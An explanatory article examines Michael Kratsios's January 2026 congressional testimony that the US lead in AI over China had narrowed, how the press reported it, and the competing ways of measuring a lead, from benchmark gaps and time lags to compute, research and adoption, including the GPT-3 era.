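# Kratsios's January 2026 testimony on the narrowing US lead in AI

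## What Kratsios told the subcommittee and how it was reported

On 14 January 2026 Michael Kratsios, science adviser to President Donald Trump, testified to a US House subcommittee about the administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). He said the United States had held a "comfortable" lead in AI in 2020 and that by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly". Six days later the Indian news agency IANS reported the testimony as a warning that China was closing the gap.

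Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which develops the president's science and technology policy and coordinates the federal agencies that carry it out. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025. During Trump's first term, he served as US chief technology officer and as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. His praise for the American position in 2020 therefore covered a period when he helped run technology policy.

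Kratsios was the only witness before the House Science Committee's subcommittee on research and technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Haley Stevens of Michigan is its senior Democrat. Brian Babin of Texas and Zoe Lofgren of California, the full committee's chair and senior Democrat, also took part. According to the hearing charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), members were to examine the administration's AI strategy and gather material for legislation, including a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, under which federal agencies support AI research.

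That strategy is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. It has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure (data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them), and AI diplomacy and security abroad. OSTP led its drafting and oversees its execution, so Kratsios was reporting to Congress on his own office's plan.

A few terms come up in nearly every comparison of American and Chinese AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are public. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Kratsios spoke mostly of the AI stack, the layers an AI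 service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

### The sentence about the gap

Kratsios (2026) made the claim in a single sentence near the end of his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*. He wrote that "the American innovation enterprise held a comfortable lead in AI" in 2020 over the country's "closest competitors", but that by 2024 "the gap had begun to close significantly". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), published on the news site Tech Policy Press, confirms that he read the sentence aloud at the hearing without changing a word.

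Kratsios did not say here which countries the "closest competitors" were, and China does not appear anywhere in his written statement. China is still the natural inference, and his later answers support it. When Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked which countries were best prepared to deploy AI infrastructure, Kratsios replied that the places wanting to build clusters of chips for training large models were "us, China, and maybe a couple others".

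He also gave no measure of the lead. The "American innovation enterprise" could be only the country's AI companies, or its universities and federal laboratories as well; elsewhere in the hearing he described American research as an ecosystem of all of these. Its lead "in AI" could be in the quality of models, in chips, in published research, in money or in the number of users, and these can move in different directions over the same four years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and foreign models, and he could have cited the assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that it published in the autumn of 2025. Obernolte praised that assessment in his opening remarks, minutes before Kratsios spoke. Kratsios did not mention it, and none of the 22 members who questioned him asked which gap he meant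 or how he had measured it.

His comparison also omits 2025. It stops more than a year before the hearing, so a listener could not tell from it whether the gap had kept closing, held steady or widened again.

The choice of years makes more sense in context. Just before giving them, Kratsios recalled that Trump had called for the AI Action Plan in his first week back in office, and added that the need for renewed effort "was clear". The sentence about the gap explains that need. Just after it, he credited Trump with restoring "a spirit of confidence" to American innovation, but he did not claim in the statement that the lead itself had grown back. 2020 was the last full year of Trump's first term and 2024 the last full year of Joe Biden's presidency, so the whole decline falls between Trump's two terms. That doesn't make the claim false, but it suggests that Kratsios picked the dates to fit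 a change of government, and he offered no turning point in the technology to explain them.

### The same sentence four months earlier

Kratsios had already used the sentence, word for word, in *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025, seven weeks after the AI Action Plan came out. He went on to say, "We stood in danger of losing our preeminence in this critical technology", and added that the country had also been in danger of losing its "national nerve".

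Kratsios's January statement to the House left out that warning, which made it milder than the September one, though the September statement had already put the danger in the past tense. Both statements move from the closing gap to the spirit of confidence, and both include the line about "responsible boldness" in place of fear, so the January text looks like a shortened version of the September one. Kratsios may have dropped the warning for length, or because six months of carrying out the plan had made it less suitable.

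At the Senate hearing, as later in January, Kratsios's answers contrasted with his prepared text. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Ted Budd of North Carolina asked him what made up the American technology stack. Kratsios named chips, algorithms and applications, and said the United States had the best chips and the best models. He argued that the government should promote them abroad now, so that American products would already be in place by the time China could export its own chips.

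Kratsios left the sentence out of his next statement to the House committee, on 22 July 2026. He wrote instead, in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (Kratsios, 2026), that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower". This broader remark covers science and industry as a whole and includes no dates.

### "A very distinct and very obvious lead"

Late in the January hearing, Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, asked what would happen if the world adopted China's technical standards for AI. Kratsios recalled travelling during Trump's first term to persuade other governments not to buy 5G equipment from China's Huawei. By then, he said, the damage was done. He wanted the United States to be the first mover in AI, and he thought it could be, because it had "a very distinct and very obvious lead in all levels of the AI stack". He said it had the best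 chips, models and applications. He did not know how long the lead would last, and said "the Chinese are running ahead just as fast". For now, he said, there was a "window in time" to make the American stack the world's dominant one.

An earlier answer suggests the same thing. Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, told Kratsios that China was starting to take the lead in open-weight models, with more than a dozen on the market. He replied that America's competitors emphasise open release "because they are behind", and that the maker of a "suboptimal" model gives it away to try to win users.

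Within about two hours, Kratsios said that the US lead in AI had narrowed significantly and that nobody could miss it. The two descriptions may not be compatible.

The two statements are logically compatible, because a country can lose much of its lead and still be clearly ahead. They also refer to different dates, 2024 and January 2026, and the lead could have grown in between. And they may not be about the same thing, since the "innovation enterprise" in the prepared text is vaguer than the chips, models and applications in the answer to Webster.

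Others have held both views without contradiction. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described a tight race with China at a Harvard forum in October 2026 but also said that the United States "still holds a material lead at the frontier", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan, though, put the lead at about six months. With that figure, readers can see how a lead could be both narrow and material, and anyone who disagrees has a specific claim to dispute.

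Kratsios's pair of claims is harder to pin down. For the gap to have closed *significantly* by 2024 and the lead to be *very obvious* at every level of the stack a year later, either the lead in 2020 must have been very large or the United States must have regained ground during 2025. The evidence could support either explanation, and Kratsios didn't commit himself to one. His remark about speed doesn't settle the question. Taken literally, it described a gap that had stopped closing, since two countries moving equally fast stay the same distance apart. But he was speaking off the cuff and almost certainly meant it as a warning, so it would be unwise to infer much from the wording.

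Kratsios used the closing gap to explain why the country had needed the AI Action Plan, the obvious lead to explain why other countries would want to buy American technology, and the doubt about how long that lead would last as a reason to hurry. Together, these claims make a coherent case for an export drive. They also let an official stress the danger or the success as the occasion requires, and without a stated measure it is difficult to show that either emphasis is wrong.

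### What the press made of it

Most reporters at the hearing passed over the sentence about the gap. GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) covered job cuts at federal agencies and NIST's budget. McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, opened with Kratsios's case for replacing separate state AI laws with a federal standard, and called competition from China a recurring theme of the hearing. Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* included only one remark about the size of the American lead, the "very distinct and very obvious lead" from Kratsios's answer to Webster. Lima-Strong's list of key moments does not mention the lead.

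The exception was IANS's wire story of 20 January, *Trump's Science adviser warns China closing AI gap, urges Congress to act*, which opens with the statement that Kratsios "has warned that China is rapidly narrowing America's lead". Anyone who read only that story would have formed nearly the opposite impression from a reader of Scientific American.

In its opening, IANS fairly inferred, for the reasons above, that the competitor is China. Kratsios did say that the gap had narrowed by 2024, but the agency added that China *is* narrowing it, and *rapidly*. He used the past tense about a period that ended a year earlier, and his only comment on China's pace in 2026 was "just as fast". IANS also reported him as saying that the US had moved from clear advantage to intensifying competition. The suggestion that the advantage is no longer clear fits poorly with his answer to Webster, in which he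 described a "very obvious lead", a phrase IANS left out.

The headline's other claim, that Kratsios urged Congress to act, is loosely true. He asked for "regulatory clarity and certainty" and for help with a national framework for AI law, but he did not give the closing gap as the reason. When Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, gave him the rest of a five-minute turn to say what he needed from Congress to win "this war", Kratsios talked about funding and data-sharing for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, and did not mention China or the gap.

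The quotations are less reliable than the paraphrase. The IANS version split the key sentence into two, "In 2020, the American innovation enterprise held a comfortable lead in AI" and "By 2024, that gap had begun to close significantly." It kept the years and the main claim but dropped "over our closest competitors", the only indication of whom Kratsios was comparing the United States with. The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*, a South China Morning Post report on the Senate hearing the previous September, handled the phrase "closest competitors" better. It added "such as China" outside the quotation marks, so readers can see that those words are the reporter's.

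A second quotation does not appear in the transcript. "We are at a critical moment," IANS quoted Kratsios as saying. "If we act decisively, the American AI stack can become the dominant stack worldwide." Lima-Strong's transcript is lightly edited, and he asks readers to check quotations against the official audio, but the difference here is more than a word or two. Kratsios told Webster that the country was at a "very important singular moment" and had a window in which to make "the American AI stack the dominant stack globally". He expressed the same ambition but did not say that success depended on acting decisively. The closest phrase in the hearing came from Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, who said that the United States "must move decisively". IANS seems to have printed a paraphrase inside quotation marks, which made the remark sound more like a plea to Congress than it was.

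IANS also attributed some of Babin's points to Obernolte. It reported that Obernolte warned that the Chinese Communist Party was undermining American advantages through research espionage, AI-enabled cyberattacks and control of critical infrastructure. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* says the party sought to undermine US leadership, and it calls AI-enabled cyberattacks a growing threat in a separate passage that does not mention China. It was Babin who raised espionage. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing* lists research espionage and AI-enabled cyberattacks among the risks from foreign AI efforts, particularly the party's, and then praises the AI Action Plan for strengthening the protection of critical infrastructure. Neither chairman mentioned China controlling that infrastructure.

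IANS also credited Kratsios with highlighting the national laboratories as hosts of some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but it was Babin who made that point and named the three machines. IANS reported that Babin compared the moment to earlier races in space and nuclear energy, but he had only listed both among the complicated subjects on which his committee had made policy.

McKenzie made a similar error to IANS, crediting Kratsios with Biggs's hope of "American technological and scientific dominance for our future generations". Such errors mostly leave the policy positions intact, since the Republicans on the panel and Kratsios broadly agreed. They matter more for a claim like this one, which is of interest only for how strongly a senior official put it and about whom. Babin gave a milder account than the wire story later in the year. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin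 at Full Committee Markup*, he recalled a discussion of American innovation and of the security challenges from foreign competitors, with China investing heavily in AI. New Kerala's *US Science Adviser Warns China Closing AI Gap, Urges Congress to Act*, a reprint of the IANS story, displayed the "critical moment" lines as a separate quotation with Kratsios's name beneath them.

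## What it means to lead in AI

A country can lead in AI by having the best model, the most resources, the strongest research or the most users. Kratsios did not say which he meant, and specialists have not settled on a measure either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for AI policy, treats how to measure the US lead as an open question, with possible measures including compute, Chinese chip production, benchmark results and company resources.

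### Four kinds of lead

There are two ways to compare the best models. The score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same time. The time lag is the number of months between the release of an American model and that of the first Chinese model to match it.

A US lead in benchmark scores is comfortable if it is bigger than the usual gain from one model to the next, because a single Chinese release is then unlikely to erase it. The lead is closing if it shrinks on several benchmarks where the best models still score well below the maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. The gap on a saturated benchmark shrinks even if the stronger model is as far ahead as ever.

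A time lag is comfortable if it is longer than the interval between American models, because American companies will have released a newer model by the time a Chinese company catches up. The lag is shrinking if Chinese companies match each new American model faster than they matched the previous one. Nobody can know the lag behind the newest American model until a Chinese model equals it, so the most recent figure is always an estimate. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that most experts put it at about half a year, but said there was no firm way to measure it.

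Resources are a better guide to future models than to present ones. On the day Kratsios testified, the House Foreign Affairs Committee heard a case for judging the race by resources from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. Its testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), named engineers, data, cheap electricity, popular applications and, above all, powerful computers as the keys to AI leadership. A lead in compute is comfortable if Chinese companies could not train a frontier model even by pooling all the chips they can get. It is narrowing if the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls. The absolute difference can mislead, because it doubles if both countries double their chips, even though their relative positions haven't changed. The same is true of money and skilled people.

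However, a laboratory's resources don't fully determine how good its models are. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories had stayed close behind with much less compute. He thought they had probably done it by designing models efficiently, smuggling chips, using computing power abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

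A country's lead in research is comfortable if it produces most of the methods that other laboratories build on, and narrowing if a rival produces a growing share of the most influential work. Paper counts are a crude measure of this. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Jeffrey Ding (2023), a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that reports of a Chinese lead in elite AI research tended to rely on journal articles. He thought conference papers were a better guide in such a fast-moving field, and by that measure the United States was ahead. Paper counts also miss some of American companies' best work because, as Chan pointed out, these companies now share less of their most advanced research.

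The last kind of lead is in how widely AI is used. At home, this depends on how many firms and public agencies have built AI into their daily work. The lead is comfortable if a rival would need years of training and reorganisation to catch up, and closing if the rival's firms are adopting AI faster. Abroad, it depends on whose models and chips other countries choose. That lead is comfortable if switching would be expensive for customers, and closing if new customers start with Chinese products. Even so, two sensible measures of use can give different results. Chan noted that developers download Chinese open-weight models more often, while American companies earn far more from theirs.

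### How the score gap can grow while the time lag shrinks

Suppose that the best American model gains 10 points a month on a test with no maximum score, and that the best Chinese model follows the same path 12 months later. The score gap is whatever the Americans gained in those 12 months:

score gap = points gained per month × time lag in months

Suppose that scores grow by 10 points a month and Chinese developers lag by 12 months. The gap is 10 × 12 = 120 points. Now suppose that growth doubles to 20 points a month and the lag falls to 8 months. Once the faster growth has lasted eight months, the gap is 20 × 8 = 160 points. Chinese developers now reach each level four months sooner than before, but they are 40 points further behind.

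| | Points gained per month | Time lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 12 months | 120 points |
| Faster growth, shorter lag | 20 | 8 months | 160 points |
| Faster growth, break-even lag | 20 | 6 months | 120 points |
| Slower growth, longer lag | 5 | 18 months | 90 points |

When growth doubles, the lag has to fall below six months before the gap in points shrinks. In the last row, progress slows and the follower takes longer to catch up, but the gap in points still narrows. The claim that the gap had "begun to close significantly" could therefore be true of the gap in months but false of the gap in points, or vice versa.

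### Which models to compare

Public tests show who has released the best model, but someone may have a better one that is unreleased. Comparing release dates can therefore understate the US lead. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in October, the lag is three months by release date but nine by completion date. If Chinese companies hold models back too, release dates can instead overstate the lead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

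A ranking by best model also doesn't show how many strong developers a country has. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI and world order, described three Chinese companies with strong open-weight models: Moonshot with Kimi K3, DeepSeek with V4 Pro and Zhipu with GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, so China trailed on the best-model measure. But China could stay close even if one of these three developers failed, unlike a country that depends on a single laboratory.

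Matching a known result is also easier than reaching it first, because the follower knows that the goal is attainable and often knows roughly how the leader got there. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding called China "still very much a fast follower". Leading Chinese AI researchers discussed the same difference at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026, four days before Kratsios testified. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone had shown that a technical approach worked, Chinese teams could quickly replicate it and in some areas do better. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, because of China's shortage of compute. Both could be right, since a follower can cut its lag to a few weeks without ever taking the lead.

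### What the two countries are competing for

How much a lead matters depends on what the winner gets. Many people in Washington and in American AI companies think the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the feedback loop their argument depends on. AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that speed up the research further, until progress becomes an "intelligence explosion". A country that entered the loop a few months early could pull away from its rival and stay ahead for good. VandeHei summed up the American view as the belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "wins everything".

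The view has influential supporters. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes it, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

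In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes what he calls the "durable lead assumption". He argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for anyone to keep an advantage, and he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The gap is in scores, so it doesn't show how many months behind the Chinese systems were. The figure is some evidence that leads don't last while people do most AI research, as they did in that period, but the people Abiri is arguing with expect that to change.

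Ding thinks that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leaders of past industrial revolutions adopted general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, across their whole economies, and did not necessarily monopolise the cutting-edge inventions. Such adoption takes schools and training that teach many people to use the technology, and close links between universities and business. The Foundation for American Innovation compares Ding's theory to a marathon, and the older theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries, to a sprint.

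In his 2023 testimony, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure invention and those that measure diffusion, the spread of technology through an economy. China's average world rank was 13.8 on invention, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. The index covers science and technology in general rather than AI specifically, but the size of the American advantage depended on which group of indicators was used. Ding called China's weakness a "diffusion deficit" and concluded that the American lead in AI should endure. He limited this claim to economic growth and said that for military power it might be right to give priority to invention.

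China's government has since made diffusion a national priority. VandeHei reported that it aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and he judged that China would be better placed than the United States to use its models if they caught up. If he is right, senators now have reason to worry under the same theory that Ding used to reassure them in 2023.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

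Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He had set out the evidence two months earlier in a newsletter, *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). China's national AI plan of 2017 mentions general AI once in passing, and the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which promotes adoption, does not mention it directly. Chan also argued that a government racing to build AGI would rush to import advanced Nvidia chips, take over companies' data centres to pool compute and turn away from open-weight models, and he saw no sign of this. He limited his claim to officials, acknowledging that the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies talk openly about building AGI.

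Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that the Communist Party treats frontier research and diffusion as two halves of one strategy. Its best evidence is institutional, such as the new institute for general AI that the city of Beijing and national ministries backed in 2020. Its reading of national policy depends more on inference, because it finds AGI in the same AI+ initiative that Chan said does not directly mention AGI. It also stresses Xi Jinping's call at an April 2025 Politburo session to "win the advantage" in AI, but Xinhua (2025) reported that at the same session Xi wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

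Better evidence against Chan came in March 2026, between his newsletter and his testimony. China's new Five-Year Plan includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but found the wording cautious. Whether it is the first is debatable, because the Chinese term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI" and was already in the 2017 plan. Still, a goal in a Five-Year Plan carries more weight than a passing mention. Chan's testimony cites the new plan on robots and chips but omits this goal.

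Later evidence is mixed on whether China will turn away from openness, the change that Chan said would change his mind. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies now needed official approval to travel abroad, and the talks that Fortune described in July covered open-weight models too. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Shanghai conference that month, found that Chinese laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models. They took AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several.

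In November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals that threaten human survival. The idea behind the American race to AGI has therefore reached official Chinese writing, but as a danger rather than something to pursue. Chan's claim that AGI is not the goal now looks too strong, though his narrower claim that Beijing is not racing toward it holds up better.

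### What a lead of several months is worth

If the feedback loop is real and fast, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If AI systems made research ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace. But the leader would have to be ahead when the loop began and stop its rival from stealing or copying the result, and a six-month lead in 2026 guarantees neither.

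The same six months matter little on Ding's view. If a technology takes 20 years to spread through an economy, six months is only one-fortieth of that, and a country with better training or firms more willing to adopt the technology could easily catch up. Ding acknowledges that the inventor gets a head start on adoption, but the inventor can waste it. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible exception, in which very capable AI solves the problems that usually slow adoption. The past would then be a poor guide, and the first country to build such systems might also be the first to spread them.

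If Chan is right about Beijing's priorities, a lag of several months does China little harm wherever a slightly older and cheaper model is good enough, as it may be in many factories and offices. The lag matters more in work that needs the best model. Chan thought the Americans would have "the decisive advantage" in a contest decided only by computing power and by who built AGI first.

Kratsios wanted American products in place abroad before Chinese chips arrived, so for him the months of lead were time to sell. That time is more valuable the harder it is for customers to switch later. Changing to another model can be as simple as sending requests to a different company, while replacing a data centre full of chips is slow and expensive, so for his purpose a lead in chips may matter more than a lead in models.

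## Whether the American lead was comfortable in 2020

Kratsios gave no measure of the American lead in 2026, but he had offered several in 2019, when he was US chief technology officer. Other people were also measuring the lead then, and some of them thought China was already level or ahead. This evidence dates from 2018 to 2021 and covers models far weaker than those of 2026, so it can only show the starting point of Kratsios's comparison.

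### What Kratsios said at the time

In July 2018, as deputy chief technology officer, Kratsios said he was "always going to bet on the American innovation ecosystem". Nextgov's *White House Official* (2018) reported that he meant federal funding, private companies and universities working together. The "American innovation enterprise" in his later testimony probably included all three. Nextgov also quoted Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who said parts of such a system were emerging in China and warned against taking American leadership for granted.

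Kratsios gave his fullest account of the American lead on 10 September 2019, in *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum* (Kratsios, 2019). He said the United States had about 2,000 AI companies, more than double its closest competitor, and 17 of the world's 32 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion. Venture capital funding for American AI in 2018 was roughly twice the closest competitor's, and some of the largest American technology companies had together spent about six times as much on AI research as their foreign counterparts. He also counted top universities and citations. These figures describe a lead in resources and research but don't compare the capabilities of American and Chinese systems.

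In the same speech he said that China was "working to catch up", and he complained that people comparing the two governments' AI spending were comparing unlike things. The South China Morning Post's *US tech chief* reported him as saying that China was narrowing the gap quickly, which is stronger than anything in the published text. IANS similarly reported his testimony six years later in stronger terms than he had used.

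Kratsios was less relaxed about foreign markets. At the Web Summit technology conference in November 2019, he criticised countries still considering Chinese companies for 5G networks or AI development, according to The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks*.

Kratsios spoke confidently about the American lead in 2020. In February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), which opens with a letter he co-signed, called the United States the global leader in AI "research, development, and adoption", but added that continued leadership was "not predetermined". The same month, he told the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that American work on AI and quantum computing had the most cited papers, the most private investment and the most government funding, as Broadband Breakfast's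 *U.S. Progress on AI and Quantum Computing Will Best China* (2020) reported. By August he was at the Pentagon, where he said that American government, companies and universities produced advances "other nations can't even dream of", according to Vergun's *Official Says US Must Retain Technology Edge In Face Of Threats* (2020).

Kratsios did not call the lead comfortable in any of these statements, but in 2020 he sounded at least as sure of it as that word implies, so his later account is consistent with his earlier ones. Both the earlier and later accounts are still weak evidence that the lead was comfortable, because in 2020 he was praising the record of the administration he served, and in 2026 a big early lead helped his argument.

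### GPT-3 and the first large Chinese models

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is stronger evidence of a comfortable lead than any of the figures Kratsios used. It is a language model, a program that can write and answer questions after learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of mostly English text. Earlier models usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often manage one after seeing a few examples in the request, which researchers call few-shot learning.

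China had no model comparable to GPT-3 in 2020. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, date the country's first large model of this general type, CPM, to 1 December 2020. It came from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 67 times as many. CPM was closer in size to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, which had 1.5 billion.

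Chinese developers then quickly built much bigger models. The table gives training compute in petaFLOP/s-days, where one unit is the work of a machine doing a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.

| Model | Main developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 207 billion | 796 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | unclear |
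| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion | about 3,634 |

A Chinese model surpassed GPT-3 in parameter count within 11 months. But a model's ability also depends on how much text it learns from, so parameter count can be misleading. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes training a model of that name on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips, with a collection of Chinese text about twice the size of GPT-3's. Ding and Xiao found that the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Although PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, it received less than a quarter of the training compute.

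Parameter counts are also hard to compare across different designs. GPT-3 is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters to process every word. A "mixture of experts" model sends each word through only a few of its parts, which lets developers add parameters with little extra computation. Alibaba's M6-10T, released in October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. According to Ding and Xiao, its training took ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips. Even at the chips' top rated speed, about 125 trillion calculations a second each, that comes to 640 petaFLOP/s-days, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total.

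Wu Dao 2.0 attracted the most attention. Tsinghua University called it the world's largest language model, and Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* said it could seemingly do everything GPT-3 could and more. Ding and Xiao concluded that it was overhyped. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other uses, and no paper clearly described a single system with 1.75 trillion parameters. Some of its benchmark scores may not be comparable with GPT-3's, because the two teams may have worded their prompts differently.

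Few tests covered both countries' models, partly because many of the Chinese ones worked only in Chinese. Zeng and colleagues ran their few-shot tests on versions of PanGu-α with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so there were no few-shot scores for the full-sized model to compare with GPT-3's. A clearer comparison came two years after GPT-3. Tsinghua KEG, the university group behind GLM-130B, reported that on 3 July 2022 its model passed GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with 44.8% of answers correct. The developers did the scoring themselves. Another Chinese model might have reached that level earlier without being tested, so two years is closer to an upper limit on the American lead than a firm measurement of it.

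China therefore lagged GPT-3 by 11 months in parameters, about 17 months in training compute (with Yuan 1.0) and up to about two years in exam scores. OpenAI had taken about 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The American lead was longer than that in compute and exam scores, so it was comfortable.

Ding and Xiao were less impressed by the American lead and judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind. They based this partly on the models' size and partly on test results. In July 2021 Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 ranked first on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English comprehension. This was a real achievement, but developers normally train a model on examples of each SuperGLUE task first, and GPT-3 stood out for needing no such training. Chinese developers were closer in image generation. In May 2021 the Chinese team behind CogView reported better results than OpenAI's DALL-E, which was only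 four months old.

### The Center for Data Innovation's scorecard

Castro and McLaughlin (2021) compared the United States, China and the European Union in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a January 2021 paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They used 30 metrics in six categories: talent, research, commercial development, hardware, adoption and data. The United States scored 44.6 out of 100, China 32.0 and the European Union 23.3, according to Supply Chain Management Review. Castro and McLaughlin called this a "substantial overall lead" but said that China had kept narrowing the gap in some important areas.

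The American lead grew slightly, from 11.9 points in 2019 to 12.6 in 2021. In the first edition, the think tank ITIF (2019) gave the United States 44.2 points and China 32.3. China could still have gained in particular categories. Chinascope quotes the 2021 report as updating only 15 of the metrics and adding one, so about half of the scorecard used older figures and the 0.7-point change means little.

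In both editions the three scores add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they seem to be shares of a fixed total. If so, the United States had about 1.4 times China's share, and China could have improved a lot between editions without gaining a point if the other two had improved just as fast.

The ranking depended on what its designers counted. In the 2019 edition, the United States led in talent, research, development and hardware, and China led in adoption and data, according to the South China Morning Post. Anyone who cared most about adoption could have put China first. Kratsios cited that edition in his 2019 speech as proof of America's edge, but five months later his office claimed the United States led in adoption too. Ding's figures on the spread of technology in general fit the office's claim better than the ranking's finding on adoption.

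Castro (2021), summarising the think tank's report, predicted that China would eventually close the overall gap unless the US government developed and funded a more active AI strategy.

### The case that China was level or ahead

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the most prominent people to doubt the American lead. According to Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding's *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, he predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. In 2020 he and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, addressed the question in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* Allison set out the argument at length in The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, writing that Beijing was trying to master AI and succeeding.

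Allison expected China to win if the 2020s were spent putting known methods to use, because it could collect more good data and had plenty of workers to clean it. If progress came from breakthroughs as big as deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, he thought the United States had the advantage. GPT-3 fits the second case better. It needed a great deal of data, but its main novelty was what a very large model could do without being retrained for each task.

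Face recognition fits the first case, and American companies had no comfortable lead in it. A developer needs many labelled photographs and willing customers, and Chinese companies had both, with the police among their biggest buyers. In tests that NIST published in 2018, the Chinese companies Yitu and SenseTime had some of the most accurate algorithms. Chinese firms were also working on related kinds of surveillance. The Belfer Center illustrated Allison and Schmidt's paper with a photograph from Watrix, a Beijing start-up whose software identified people by their body shape and walk when cameras could not see their faces.

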